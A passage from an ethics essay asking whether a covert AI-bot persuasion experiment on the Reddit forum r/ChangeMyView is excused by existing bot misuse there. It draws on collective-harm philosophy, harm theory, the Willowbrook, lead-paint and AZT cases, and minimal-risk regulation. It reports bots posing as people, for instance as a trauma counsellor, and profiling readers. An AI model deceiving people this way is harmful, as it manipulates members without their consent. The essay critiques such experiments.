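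Tiny effects add up. A commuter who delays a thousand people by two seconds each takes up as much of their time in total as one who delays a hundred people by twenty seconds each. Parfit believed that this holds even for effects too small to notice. A laboratory that accepts this view has to multiply its small effect on each person by the number of people affected, and on a large forum the total may not be small.

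Another of Parfit's cases shows that one more bot could add to the harm even if members wouldn't notice it. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which shares it equally among a thousand thirsty men in the desert, so each man gets a thousandth of each pint. A man who has drunk nothing could notice that much, but Parfit supposes that he couldn't notice another thousandth once he has drunk a tenth of a pint. The earlier contributions make the later ones imperceptible, but a whole pint still relieves far more thirst than a tenth. Similarly, people who meet many bots may be unable to notice another long before the total harm levels off.

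Parfit's other explanation is that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm. This matters to a laboratory because of a further case, the Single Torturer. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns of the switch would produce. He presses the button once. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed because the effect is imperceptible and the torturer belongs to no group of torturers.

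The Single Torturer is the closest case in this literature to a researcher who arrives on a forum full of bots, but the researcher's position is worse because other people caused the existing manipulation, so there is a group to join. The laboratory can object that it doesn't share the spammers' aims, but Parfit's principle for such cases doesn't require shared aims. It requires that people suffer most if everyone acts in this way, and that each contributor knows this and expects enough others to do so. The principle would not apply if the laboratory showed that the harm had stopped growing altogether, so that its own comments made nothing worse.

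Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why an act that makes no difference to a harm should count among the acts that cause it. Parfit had tried to specify who belongs to the group that causes the harm, but later admitted that his attempt excluded the very people it was meant to include. Nefsky does not conclude that such acts are harmless. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that appeals to joint responsibility work only once we can see how a single act might influence the outcome, and that an act can help bring about an outcome without deciding it alone. Critics of a laboratory therefore have to explain how its comments help to wear down trust or exhaust moderators, rather than just point out that others misuse bots too.

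*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) offers such an explanation, based on expected effects. (Shrader-Frechette (1987) had already argued that probabilistic risk assessment deals with supposedly imperceptible effects better than Parfit's approach does.) If a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have been sold, most purchases change nothing. But a customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised and killed. Kagan thinks that all collective harms involve such triggers. Even in the torture case, a victim who says "no" when asked about pain at the start and "yes" at the end must change the answer somewhere in between.

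A laboratory's claim that "we will probably make no difference" can therefore be true without being a defence, because a 10% chance of destroying a forum counts as a tenth of the harm of destroying it. Kagan's approach also helps with the ten teams. If a team has no idea how many of the other nine will go ahead, and so treats every number from none to nine as equally likely, it should expect to add 3.9 units of harm under the square-root curve. Ten such estimates add up to the true total. Kagan allows an exception for people who know that their own act will make no difference. A customer with reliable information that exactly 66 other chickens will be sold that day can buy the 67th without affecting any order. A laboratory could claim this exception only with good evidence of where the breaking point is and of what everyone else will do.

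Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, criticises the expected-effects reply, and the blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) summarises one of the reasons. Supply chains contain buffers, so a shopper who understands them may be confident that one purchase is nowhere near a threshold. Similarly, forum moderators with plenty of spare time could absorb a few hundred extra comments, and a laboratory that had established this would have a good argument that its experiment would not overburden them. That argument would be strongest on a quiet forum with few bots, whereas the existing-misuse argument needs a forum that already has many.

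Budolfson has also argued that one car journey cannot matter to the climate, because other drivers would have crossed any threshold an instant later anyway. This argument is weaker for a forum, where far fewer people contribute. If r/ChangeMyView received 90 AI comments a day and would collapse after 5,000 of them (an invented breaking point), it would last about 56 days. The Zurich team's 10 to 15 extra comments a day would make it collapse six to eight days sooner, so a single team can be a large part of a forum's problem.

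In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky raises a different objection to judging acts by their expected effects. She compares Ms Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, with Ms Green, who hardly ever drives but occasionally goes to the woods to hike. One trip by each might produce the same emissions and so the same expected harm. If that harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure of a drive, Lavish does nothing wrong by driving. If it is large enough to condemn her, it condemns Green as well, which seems much too strict. A laboratory would like its experiment to be judged like one of Green's rare trips. But other things being equal, 400 deceptive comments have the same expected effect on a forum's trust whether they are a laboratory's only batch or one of a marketing firm's weekly batches. If 400 comments are too few to matter, the firm can excuse each of its batches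 in turn. The laboratory has to distinguish itself from the firm in some other way, such as by the value of what it will learn.

Philosophers still dispute whether every collective harm has a threshold. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees with Nefsky that Kagan's argument has serious gaps, but holds that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every case. Still, crossing a threshold may make no difference that anyone can perceive, and if only perceptible differences matter morally, it may do no harm that counts. This problem is serious for the torture case but less so for forums, where a moderator's resignation or a member's departure is a definite event.

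Another blog post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), contains the most favourable case for "ours is a drop in the ocean". If everyone else is determined to cause a collective harm and is certain to succeed whatever I do, then holding back achieves nothing, and the fault lies with them. A laboratory could say this about a forum that spammers were certain to ruin. But the excuse covers only the harm the spammers would have done anyway, so it doesn't extend to deceiving a member who spends an evening confiding in the laboratory's invented trauma counsellor, since the laboratory alone is responsible for that deception.

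## Whether being no worse off excuses the researcher

Suppose a laboratory overcomes those difficulties and shows that its test would leave each member of a forum about as well off as before, so that the marginal harm is close to zero. A defender still needs two assumptions to conclude that the laboratory has done nothing wrong. The first is that a test harms nobody if it leaves nobody worse off, and the second is that a test wrongs nobody if it harms nobody. Philosophers have found serious problems with the first assumption, and doctors have relied on the second in some of the most disputed experiments of the past seventy years.

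### Harm that would have happened anyway

The formula for marginal harm is a version of what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states it this way: an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur. The "closest possible world" is the situation that would have come about instead, with as little else changed as possible. If W is how well the person's life goes, then

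harm of an event = W(without the event) − W(with the event)

and the event is harmful when the result is above zero.

The account has trouble with pre-emption. Suppose someone poisons you a minute before another person would have done so. According to the formula, the poisoner has deprived you of one minute of life. If the second poison would have been more painful, the first poisoner may even have benefited you. Most people find this absurd. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman quotes philosophers who would give up the account because of it, including one who would drop the notion of harm from moral theory.

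Hanna keeps the account but distinguishes overall harm from pro tanto harm, which is harm in some respect. Surgery that saves a life still harms the patient in one respect, by cutting them open, and that is a reason to prefer a gentler treatment if there is one. The poisoning does pro tanto harm, even if it does no overall harm, because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive the victim of a future. A bot that deceives someone can likewise do pro tanto harm even if another bot would have deceived the same person an hour later, so a marginal harm of zero shows only that the test did no overall harm.

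A different example has led philosophers to change the comparison itself. A coach loses his temper with a philosopher and chokes him. Anger-management training has taught the coach to hold back, and if he hadn't choked the man, he would have torn his arms off. The simple formula therefore implies that the choking benefited the philosopher. Immerman avoids this by comparing what the coach did with what would have happened if he had done nothing to his victim. Hanna compares it with the closest world in which the coach doesn't freely act on the intention to hurt him. Under either comparison, a research team can't excuse its study by saying it was milder than the one it would otherwise have run.

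Neither repair helps when the other threat comes from somebody else, as in the existing-misuse argument. In one of Immerman's cases, a gangster kills a politician, knowing that a rival gangster will do it if he doesn't. The politician would have died anyway, so Immerman's account implies that the gangster did not harm him. Immerman is inclined to accept this, and suggests that when several people act, we can also ask whether their acts were harmful as a set. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, would instead compare an act only with the alternatives relevant to the question that the situation raises. Whichever account of harm is right, the gangster committed murder, so it is possible to wrong people without leaving them worse off overall.

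Real pre-emption is also rarer on a forum than talk of "bots everywhere" suggests. A spammer would have to be about to deceive a particular member, then hold off because the researchers had already done so. A marketing bot could still have replied to the same post as the Zurich team.

### Glover's argument and George's job

The everyday form of the excuse is "If I don't do it, someone else will." In "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", Glover (1975) thought it very hard to challenge for anyone who, like him, judges acts mainly by their consequences. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course summary of the essay, he held that an act that really makes no difference isn't wrong, but that people claim their acts make no difference far more often than is true.

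One common mistake is what Glover called a size illusion. A donor says, correctly, that one gift will make no significant difference to a famine, and slides into thinking that it will make no significant difference to anyone. The person whom the gift keeps alive would disagree. A laboratory makes the same slide if it reasons that one study can't noticeably change the amount of manipulation on Reddit, and so can't matter to anyone it deceives. (On tiny harms that add up, Glover took much the same view as Parfit.)

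Glover saw a practical danger in his own view. If people generally believed that an otherwise wrong act is permissible when it makes no difference, they would excuse terrible behaviour by arguing badly that it had made no difference. He considered whether the few who could apply the principle properly should keep quiet about it. An ethics board can hardly do that, because it has to give applicants its reasons. Once a board approves one study because the forum is full of bots anyway, the next applicant will cite the decision.

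The philosopher Bernard Williams is the best-known opponent of this way of thinking. In *Against Utilitarianism*, he describes George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health with small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George objects to. The colleague points out that the research will go ahead regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and will probably speed up the research.

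For a consequentialist, George should probably accept. His family would be better off, the weapons would arrive a little later, and refusing would mainly let him feel that he had done nothing wrong. A consequentialist can also count less direct effects, such as what the work would do to George and what precedent he would set, but these may not be large enough to change the answer. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, and that George's convictions are not just one more preference to weigh against everyone else's.

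The dispute is unresolved, but even if the consequentialists are right, George's case does little to justify a laboratory testing bots on a forum. There is only one job, so by taking it George keeps a more dangerous chemist out. The laboratory would be in his position only if its bots replaced somebody else's manipulation with something milder, and they don't keep anyone else out.

### What would happen and what people are owed

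The formula for harm uses a statistical baseline, which is what would probably have happened to these people without the test. A moral baseline is what they are owed. Suppose a nurse on a badly run ward deliberately withholds a patient's medicine to see what happens. Judging by the ward's records, the patient would probably have missed the dose anyway. The nurse has made little difference relative to the statistical baseline, but relative to the moral baseline she has deprived the patient of medicine it was her job to provide.

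The two baselines give similar answers where people generally get what they are owed, but they differ where people are already being mistreated, and the existing-misuse argument relies on those cases. Security researchers who study networks of hijacked computers have used a rule that the computers' owners should end up "no worse off", and critics object to it partly for this reason.

The moral baseline is also hard to set because people disagree about what is owed and by whom. A university laboratory's obligations to the members of r/ChangeMyView mostly concern its own conduct and don't include giving them a forum without bots. It can fail to meet those obligations no matter how badly everyone else behaves.

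A defender might reply that leaving people alone is surely permissible, so an act that leaves them no worse off than being left alone must be permissible too. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer discussed an idea of this kind, which he called the non-worseness claim, though he did not accept it. In an example from Immerman's paper, a driver finds a stranger freezing to death on a lonely winter road and offers a lift to safety for an enormous sum. The stranger agrees and lives. The defender could ask how the rescue can be worse than driving past, which would have exploited nobody.

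*Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) argues against the nonworseness claim, which is that exploiting people cannot be morally worse than not dealing with them at all if the deal is voluntary, benefits both sides and has no bad effects on third parties. The article argues that sweatshop owners need not hire anyone, but if they do, they owe their workers a fair wage. *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* explains that philosophers concentrate on voluntary, mutually beneficial deals because those raise the hardest questions.

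A covert test isn't one of those deals. Its subjects haven't agreed to it, and under the existing-misuse argument they are only no worse off, not better off. The Zurich team could best answer that people on r/ChangeMyView ask for counter-arguments and that many of them awarded the bots a delta, so they got something they valued. But they had asked for arguments on a forum whose rules forbade undisclosed AI. The third condition is also doubtful, because the moderators who have to deal with the aftermath are third parties. So even someone who fully accepts that the subjects are no worse off cannot use that claim to defend the experiment.

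### Willowbrook

Doctors made the same argument about physical illness long before anyone made it about bots. Willowbrook State School, on Staten Island in New York, was an institution for children with intellectual disabilities. It had room for 3,000, but held more than 4,000 by 1955 and eventually more than 6,000. Most residents were not toilet-trained, and hepatitis, a liver infection that spreads through faeces, was always present. From 1956 a team from New York University deliberately infected newly admitted children with the local virus to study the disease and find a way to prevent it. According to *Back to WHAT?*, the studies included more than 700 children, almost 100 of whom swallowed a preparation made from the stools of infected children.

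Saul Krugman, who led most of the work, never stopped defending it. In *The Willowbrook Hepatitis Studies Revisited*, Krugman (1986) argued that most new children would have caught hepatitis anyway. Tests in the 1970s did find signs of past infection in more than 90% of residents. Krugman added that the disease was mild between the ages of three and ten, that infection would bring immunity, that the children lived in a special unit away from the institution's other diseases, and that their parents had consented.

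This is a stronger case than "no worse off", because Krugman thought the children in the unit were safer than the others. Willowbrook was a dangerous place, where a measles epidemic killed 60 children in 1960. The same team's vaccine studies helped to eliminate measles there by the end of 1963. The doctors also could not empty the wards. When the director asked about 5,000 parents whether they would discuss taking their children home, 24 replied and two children left. The hepatitis research also distinguished two types of the disease and produced a prototype vaccine against one of them. Geoffrey Edsall argued in correspondence in *The Lancet* that a controlled infection at a known time was better for a child than an uncontrolled one (Goldby, Krugman and colleagues, 1971, in *The Willowbrook Letters*).

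Infection may have been almost inevitable, but visible illness was not. In the early 1950s, about 25 in every 1,000 children developed jaundice each year. With roughly 4,500 residents and 10 to 15 admissions a week, that suggests between one in seven and one in five new arrivals would ever have developed jaundice, though these figures come from different years. In one experiment, the team gave doses that it expected to cause jaundice in half of recipients, then doubled the dose. The children had first received gamma globulin, an injection of antibodies that gives temporary protection, so the proportion who actually developed jaundice may have been much lower. Still, a defender has to show that the deliberate infection was no worse than the natural one, which doesn't follow from nearly everyone catching the virus.

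It is also doubtful that the children had to catch hepatitis when they did, because gamma globulin could have protected them for a time. The theologian Paul Ramsey, whose criticism appears alongside the letters, noted that the team's early trials had confirmed that a large enough dose protected children for seven or eight months. From September 1966 Willowbrook gave it to every new patient, which cut cases with jaundice by 80–85%. Employees began receiving it routinely before the children did. M. H. Pappworth, one of the letter-writers, said that new patients had been routinely given the drug for most of the 15 years of experiments. Going by Ramsey's start date, they had been given it for fewer than five, but the drug had been available from the start of the experiments. The team answered that the protection wore off and that only the disease gave lasting immunity.

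The isolation unit, one of Krugman's main defences, can also be used against him. A unit that kept out dysentery and respiratory infections could have kept out hepatitis too, at least while the children were in it. Krugman claimed that the infected children in the unit were better off than children on the open wards, but they were worse off than uninfected children in the same unit. Stephen Goldby made this point about baselines in his opening letter, writing that a paediatrician's duty at Willowbrook was to improve the situation, "not to turn it to his advantage for experimental purposes".

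The parents' agreement was real, but they sometimes gave it under pressure. Late in 1964 Willowbrook closed to new patients because of overcrowding, and wrote to tell parents who applied for a place. It then wrote again, sometimes only about a week later, to offer a vacancy in the hepatitis research unit. Ramsey accepted that nobody had planned this timing, and thought the team had otherwise handled the discussions with parents well. But he doubted that anyone who badly needed care for their child could freely refuse such an offer.

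Researchers at the time also knew less about the risks than they thought. Cohen (2023), in *Dangerous Medicine*, a review of a history of American hepatitis experiments, says that scientists did not realise they were infecting people with a mixture of hepatitis A, B and C, the last two of which can cause lifelong infections. In Krugman's defence, later tests of stored blood showed that both A and B had been present on the wards since 1956, so children there would have been exposed to both anyway.

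*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* identifies no later study that deliberately gave children a disease-causing strain. It does mention another study from the same period, in which researchers in Jerusalem infected blind children with trachoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The researchers chose blind children because they were not at risk of the disease's main complication. If marginal harm were all that mattered, blind children would have been the ideal subjects.

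### The lead-paint houses

At Willowbrook the researchers passed on the infection themselves, whereas in Baltimore old paint was poisoning children before any study began. Lead damages the developing brain, and small children swallow it as paint dust and flakes. The United States banned lead in house paint only in 1978, and about 95% of the city's housing was built before then. In the worst neighbourhoods in the early 1990s, as many as 60% of the children tested had blood lead levels above the federal threshold of concern, and 15–22% had more than twice the threshold. Removing all the lead often cost more than the house was worth.

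The Kennedy Krieger Institute, a children's research centre affiliated with Johns Hopkins, therefore studied cheaper repairs that reduced the lead without eliminating it. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* says the institute recruited 108 families with young children to live in houses with differing amounts of lead, and monitored the children's blood. In two homes the children's lead levels became toxic, but the institute did not tell the families or advise them to move.

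Pollak, in *The Lead-Based Paint Abatement Repair & Maintenance Study in Baltimore*, gives the best defence of the study, though she was general counsel of Johns Hopkins Medicine and so hardly neutral. She argues that nobody was going to pay for completely clean houses and that children would go on living in contaminated ones for decades. The houses in the study put children at no greater risk than they already faced, and probably at less. It would also have been hard to learn how well partial repairs protect families without observing families in partly repaired houses. If some of those repairs worked, landlords might pay for them.

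Two families sued, alleging that the institute had been slow to report the lead in their household dust and to warn them of the danger. A lower court ruled for the institute without a trial. In 2001 Maryland's highest court reversed in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc.* and harshly criticised the study. It said that parents may not enrol a child in research that carries any risk and offers the child no treatment. The court later explained that "any risk" meant an identifiable risk beyond the minimal risk found in any activity.

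The ruling is weaker evidence against the study than its tone suggests. As Pollak notes, its only legal conclusion was that the lower court should not have decided the case without a trial, so no court had yet established the facts. Hoffmann and Rothenberg report in *Whose Duty Is It Anyway?* that the ruling's portrayal of researchers as untrustworthy shocked the research establishment. The National Academies' *Ethical Considerations for Research on Housing-Related Health Hazards Involving Children* (2005) rejected barring parents from enrolling children in research that offers them no direct benefit, and preferred the federal rules, which weigh risks against benefits.

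Pollak's defence works much better for the repairs than for the alleged silence. Partial repairs probably improved on what the families would otherwise have rented. But without the study, nobody would have tested their dust or warned them about it, so by the statistical baseline, a researcher who finds dangerous dust and says nothing leaves the family no worse off. Hardly anyone would accept that as an excuse. By measuring the dust, the institute learned something the parents urgently needed to know, and telling them would have taken almost no effort.

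Children who were not enrolled were also at risk. Justia's *Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc. v. Partlow* summarises a later case about a child who lived in one of the houses with a participant but was not in the study. The same court held that the institute owed that child a duty of care too.

### The AZT trials

The last of the medical cases is the hardest for critics of the "no worse off" argument. In 1994 the ACTG 076 trial showed that the antiviral drug AZT (zidovudine) reduced the share of babies who caught HIV from their mothers from 25.5% to 8.3%. The mothers took the drug during pregnancy and by drip in labour, and the babies took it for six weeks. The treatment cost about $800 for each mother and child, which was far too expensive for most of the countries that needed it most.

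Researchers, many of them with US government money, began testing shorter and cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. In a 1997 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the American campaign group Public Citizen counted 16 such trials in developing countries. In 15 of them, some or all of the women received no antiviral drug, and many received a placebo instead.

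Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who then led the US National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defended the trials in the same journal. They argued that women in these countries had no access to AZT, so those given the placebo lost nothing they would otherwise have had. The health ministries needed to know whether a short course was better than no treatment, because they could currently offer none. A comparison with the full treatment might have shown only that the short course was worse, not whether it was worth buying. Results from American hospitals couldn't settle this, because transmission rates vary with breastfeeding and the mother's general health.

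The women's prospects were better than "no worse off" implies. A trial in Thailand found in 1998 that a short course of AZT cut HIV transmission from about 19% to 9%. A woman who joined that trial had an even chance of getting the drug, so before random assignment her baby's risk was about 14%, compared with 19% outside the trial. She had also agreed to take part, although critics doubted that all the participants in these trials understood what a placebo was. The AZT trials come much closer than Willowbrook to meeting the conditions of the non-worseness claim.

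Lurie and Wolfe objected to the baseline. The women went without AZT because their governments couldn't afford the manufacturer's price, not because doctors doubted that the drug worked. The researchers didn't face that constraint, because manufacturers usually supplied AZT free for trials. They could have given one group the full treatment and another the short course to see whether the short course worked nearly as well. On this view, a doctor who enrols a patient owes her a proven treatment if the trial can provide one, even if she wouldn't have received it otherwise.

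If a placebo really was the only way to get an answer that would soon protect many other babies, the trials had a strong justification. But the women would have had no treatment anyway, and while this means the trials didn't make their situation worse, it doesn't explain why the researchers were entitled to leave half of them untreated. After the Thai result, several sponsors stopped using placebos in similar trials, although women outside the trials still had no AZT. If the local lack of treatment had been a sufficient excuse, the sponsors would have had no reason to stop.

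### What separates the cases

A bot's comment is not as bad as hepatitis, lead poisoning or HIV, so the medical cases don't establish that a covert test on a forum is a comparable wrong. But they show which facts people consider once they know the subjects would have been at risk anyway.

| | Source of the harm to the subjects | What the researchers could have done about it | What the subjects gained | Who agreed |
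|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willowbrook | The researchers, ahead of the wards | Given gamma globulin and withheld the virus | Isolation from other diseases, some immunity | Parents, some under pressure |
| Lead-paint study | Old paint | Warned families promptly | Partial repairs | Parents |
| AZT trials | The mothers' HIV | Given the proven treatment | An even chance of a short course | The mothers |
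| Zurich experiment | The researchers, alongside other people's bots | Reported bots to the moderators | Counter-arguments, which some valued | Nobody |

The researchers didn't create the bad conditions they found in any of these cases, so that alone can't excuse some of them. It matters more whether they added to the harm themselves. The placebo didn't give anyone HIV and the institute hadn't painted the walls, but the Willowbrook team gave children hepatitis and the Zurich team deceived people. The forum experiment resembles Willowbrook, the least defensible of the medical cases, in that respect. It is worse than all three on consent, since even at Willowbrook someone responsible for each child had signed a form.

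How far researchers could have reduced the harm depends on what they knew and controlled. The Willowbrook doctors had gamma globulin, and the Baltimore team had the dust measurements. The Zurich team had no treatment for manipulation, and nobody could fairly expect it to rid Reddit of the problem. But to prove that a forum was full of deceptive bots, a team would first have to find many of them. It would then have a list of accounts that the moderators could remove. The better its evidence that members were being deceived anyway, the harder it would be to justify withholding that list while adding more bots.

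## Minimal risk and the risks of daily life

Research rules require studies without consent to pose no more than minimal risk, so an ethics board does not have to settle whether "no worse off" is a good excuse. The third premise of the existing-misuse argument is that a test meets this requirement if it adds little harm to a forum full of manipulation. Whether the test meets it depends on what the board compares the test's risks with.

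### What the definitions compare

Under US federal regulations, a study is minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the harm or discomfort it may cause are no greater than those "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks* gives the example of taking a little blood from a healthy person, which is no riskier in a study than at a check-up. Under US National Science Foundation guidance, risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, so a small chance of severe distress can outweigh a near certainty of mild annoyance.

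The general definition does not specify whose daily life counts. According to *How best to interpret the minimal risk threshold in the EU Regulation* (Różyńska, 2025), a national commission proposed a definition for research on children in 1977 that referred to healthy children, but officials dropped the word "healthy" when they wrote the regulations because they feared it would block valuable research. The separate US definition for research on prisoners does refer to "healthy persons" (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, eCFR).

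Canada's national policy compares a study's risks with the risks participants face in "those aspects of their everyday life that relate to the research", as quoted in Acadia University's *Frequently asked questions*. This wording is the most helpful to someone defending a covert test, since the relevant aspect of everyday life could be arguing on a forum with many bots. But the policy also requires ethics boards to take special care with people who live with high risks every day. The Government of Canada's *TCPS 2* (2022) also has boards match their scrutiny of a study to its level of risk.

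The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) writes international guidelines for health research. In 2002, it judged research risks to vulnerable people against the risks of routine examinations "of such persons", which could be high if they were ill. In its 2016 guidelines, it instead used the risks of daily life or routine examinations for "an average, normal, healthy individual".

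Swiss rules for health research treat a procedure's risks as minimal if, taking into account how vulnerable the participants are, it will affect their health only slightly and temporarily. The rules don't compare these risks with those of daily life.

| Rules | Limit on harm | Whose life or examinations |
|---|---|---|
| US, general | Daily life or routine examinations | Not specified |
| US, prisoners | Daily life or routine examinations | Healthy persons |
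| Canada | Related aspects of everyday life | The participants |
| CIOMS, 2002 | Routine examinations | People like the participants |
| CIOMS, 2016 | Daily life or routine examinations | An average, healthy individual |
| Switzerland, health research | A slight, temporary effect on health | No comparison |

None of these rules clearly bound the Zurich team. The US regulations mainly cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and the CIOMS guidelines are not law. Switzerland's Human Research Act covers research on diseases and on the body's structure and function, so an experiment on changing people's opinions probably falls outside it. The remaining check was the university's own ethics review, and the team was free to ignore its advice. The US definition is still a useful test of the experiment because ethicists have argued about its meaning for decades, but failing it would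 not show that the team broke the law.

### Two readings of "daily life"

The philosopher Loretta Kopelman pointed out that "daily life" is ambiguous. On the relative reading, it means the daily life of the people in the study, so people in dangerous surroundings may face riskier research. On the uniform reading, it means the daily life of an average, healthy person in safe surroundings, and everyone has the same limit. If T is the harm that a test can be expected to do to each member of a forum, then the test is minimal risk when

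- relative reading: T ≤ the harm in the members' own daily life
- uniform reading: T ≤ the harm in an average person's daily life

Suppose an average person's daily life involves 10 units of harm a month, and bots raise that to 50 for members of one forum. A test that does 30 units of harm is minimal risk on the relative reading, but it does three times the harm allowed on the uniform reading.

The existing-misuse argument depends on the relative reading, because other people's bots raise the limit only on that reading. On the uniform reading, they can help a defender only by reducing T. Even under the square-root curve, the most favourable one considered earlier, they reduced T much less than a defender would like.

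The relative reading also allows the limit to rise over time. If a test keeps running, it becomes part of the members' daily life, which raises the limit for the next test. On the forum that starts with 50 units, the first test could add 50, the second 100 and the third 200. The tenth could add 512 times as much harm as the first, and each test would still count as minimal risk when it began.

### What the US advisers decided

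According to Różyńska, most American research ethicists, advisory bodies and regulators have chosen the uniform reading. They include the Food and Drug Administration and the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised the US health secretary. In 2005, SACHRP's *Appendix B* defined the standard for research on children as the risks that normal, average, healthy children face while "living in safe environments". It applied the same standard to American research abroad, on the grounds that living in a less safe place does not justify exposing a child to more risk.

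SACHRP extended this approach to adults in a 2008 letter. It said boards should base the benchmark on the background risks familiar to "the average person" rather than on the daily lives of the proposed subjects.

One of the examples that HHS published with the letter resembles the case of a forum full of bots. An American team wants to hold focus groups in South Asian villages devastated by a tsunami and continuing violence. Villagers who criticise the local authorities could be in danger if their remarks got out, but they already face greater dangers from hunger, illness and violence. SACHRP nevertheless classed the study as more than minimal risk, reasoning that if the villagers' hardships set the limit, studies that were too risky elsewhere would pass there.

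In another example, cocaine users take a three-hour set of memory and attention tests. The tests are harmless, but the users could lose their jobs or be prosecuted if their data leaked. SACHRP held that the risk of prosecution drug users face every day should not count in setting the minimal-risk limit. Better data protection could still bring the study under that limit.

SACHRP could only give advice, and HHS's *SACHRP Committee* page records that the government terminated it on 31 March 2025, the month the Zurich experiment ended. The general regulation still does not specify whose daily life counts, so a board that chose the relative reading would contradict expert advice more than the text.

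### Arguments for and against the relative reading

Kopelman objected mainly that the relative reading lets researchers exploit people who are already badly off. Under that reading, a child who lives beside a polluting factory would be suitable for riskier research because of the pollution. Wendler (2006), in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, observes that a daily-life standard would seem to allow enormous risks for children in war zones. South Africa's Medical Research Council avoided this problem by referring to the daily lives of people "in a stable society". The 2016 CIOMS guidelines give the example of bad road safety, which should not entitle researchers to put local people at greater risk.

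Resnik (2005), in *Eliminating the daily life risks standard from the definition of minimal risk*, would keep only the comparison with routine examinations, which is clearer and easier to apply consistently. This would rule out most covert tests on forums, since examiners don't invent life stories for themselves in routine psychological examinations. It might also rule out much harmless research. Wendler notes that the only invasive procedure American guidelines recommended for healthy children was a heel prick at birth.

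The relative reading has official support in Europe. The EU's clinical trials regulation limits the risk of some trials on children "in comparison with the standard treatment" for the child's condition. An expert group's 2017 recommendations interpreted this to mean that the acceptable risk varies with the treatment the child already receives. Różyńska makes three objections, all of which apply to forums.

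- The standard treatment may be unclear, because doctors may use several or none. The "standard" amount of manipulation on a forum is at least as hard to establish, because estimates depend so heavily on a detector's false-alarm rate. On the relative reading, an error in that rate could increase how much harm researchers were allowed to do.
- Patients whose treatment is riskier would have to bear more risk for other people's benefit. So would the members of badly moderated forums.
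- The risks of treatment are acceptable because the patient expects to benefit, so they can't justify risks that bring the patient no benefit. Spam is an even worse benchmark than treatment, because it never had a justification.

The best case for the relative reading comes from research that has to take place where the danger is. A trial of an HIV vaccine needs participants who are at some risk of catching HIV, and a limit based on life in a safe suburb might prevent the trials that people at risk most need. A similar argument applies to studying manipulation on forums where it is a problem. This argument supports choosing those forums, and perhaps accepting more than minimal risk with the members' consent, but it doesn't make a larger risk minimal.

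### Where existing misuse does belong in the assessment

The uniform reading does not require a board to ignore the subjects' circumstances. Wendler separates three comparisons that boards tend to run together:

1. Which parts of the study are research? The board compares the study with what the same people would undergo anyway, and sets aside what they would have received in any case.
2. How risky are those parts for these people? The board compares them with the alternatives that these people actually have, including nothing at all.
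3. Is the remaining risk low enough? The board compares it with the risks in an average person's daily life.

Existing misuse is relevant to the first two comparisons. If a test only recorded spam that members were about to receive anyway, the spam would not be part of the research. The Zurich team's bot comments were all part of the research, because without the experiment each reader would have seen the same thread without them. Comparing those comments with the other bots on the forum brings the subjects' own circumstances into the third comparison, where they don't belong.

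People's past experience can also change how much a procedure hurts them. In HHS's examples, an hour-long interview about dying may badly upset newly diagnosed cancer patients, but people who have discussed death for months in a support group find it easier. SACHRP therefore thought the interview could be minimal risk only for the support group. It did not apply the same reasoning to leukaemia patients who had already had several bone-marrow biopsies, because another biopsy would hurt just as much and carry the same risk of infection.

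The case for covert tests would be stronger if members of a bot-ridden forum resembled the support group. Some probably do, and are not bothered when they discover that they have been arguing with software. But a test of covert persuasion requires people who believe the bot is human. Members whose experience makes them suspicious are poor subjects, and those it deceives have evidently not learned enough from earlier bots to protect themselves. Past exposure can even make further exposure more harmful. Wendler gives the example of children who already have many blood samples taken for their treatment, for whom a few more could cause anaemia.

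### Do research risks replace ordinary ones?

An older defence of the daily-life standard resembles the existing-misuse argument but is more careful. A child who spends an hour in a research study does not spend that hour in a playground, so the risks of the study replace those of playing. If the risks are about equal, taking part doesn't make the child's day more dangerous.

Binik (2017), in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, accepts that research risks can replace daily ones for some procedures, but not for those whose effects last. A child who takes an experimental drug and then goes cycling faces the risks of both. On a forum, ten minutes with a researcher's bot may well replace ten minutes with someone else's bot, and a dull exchange about economics may have no lasting effect. But a profile of the reader's ethnicity and politics outlasts the conversation, as does the effect of learning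 that a person the reader confided in never existed.

Binik also asks why daily risks should be a moral benchmark at all. People misjudge them badly, and some are plainly unacceptable. Many children face bullying every day, but only because nobody has managed to stop it. Binik's answer is that we accept risks such as those of crossing the street because they come with ways of life that we value. For that reason the benchmark should be the lives of children who are "not unduly burdened", not the lives of whichever children happen to be in the study. (*Why the Debate over Minimal Risk Needs to be Reconsidered* goes further and argues that describing the dispute as uniform against relative holds up progress.)

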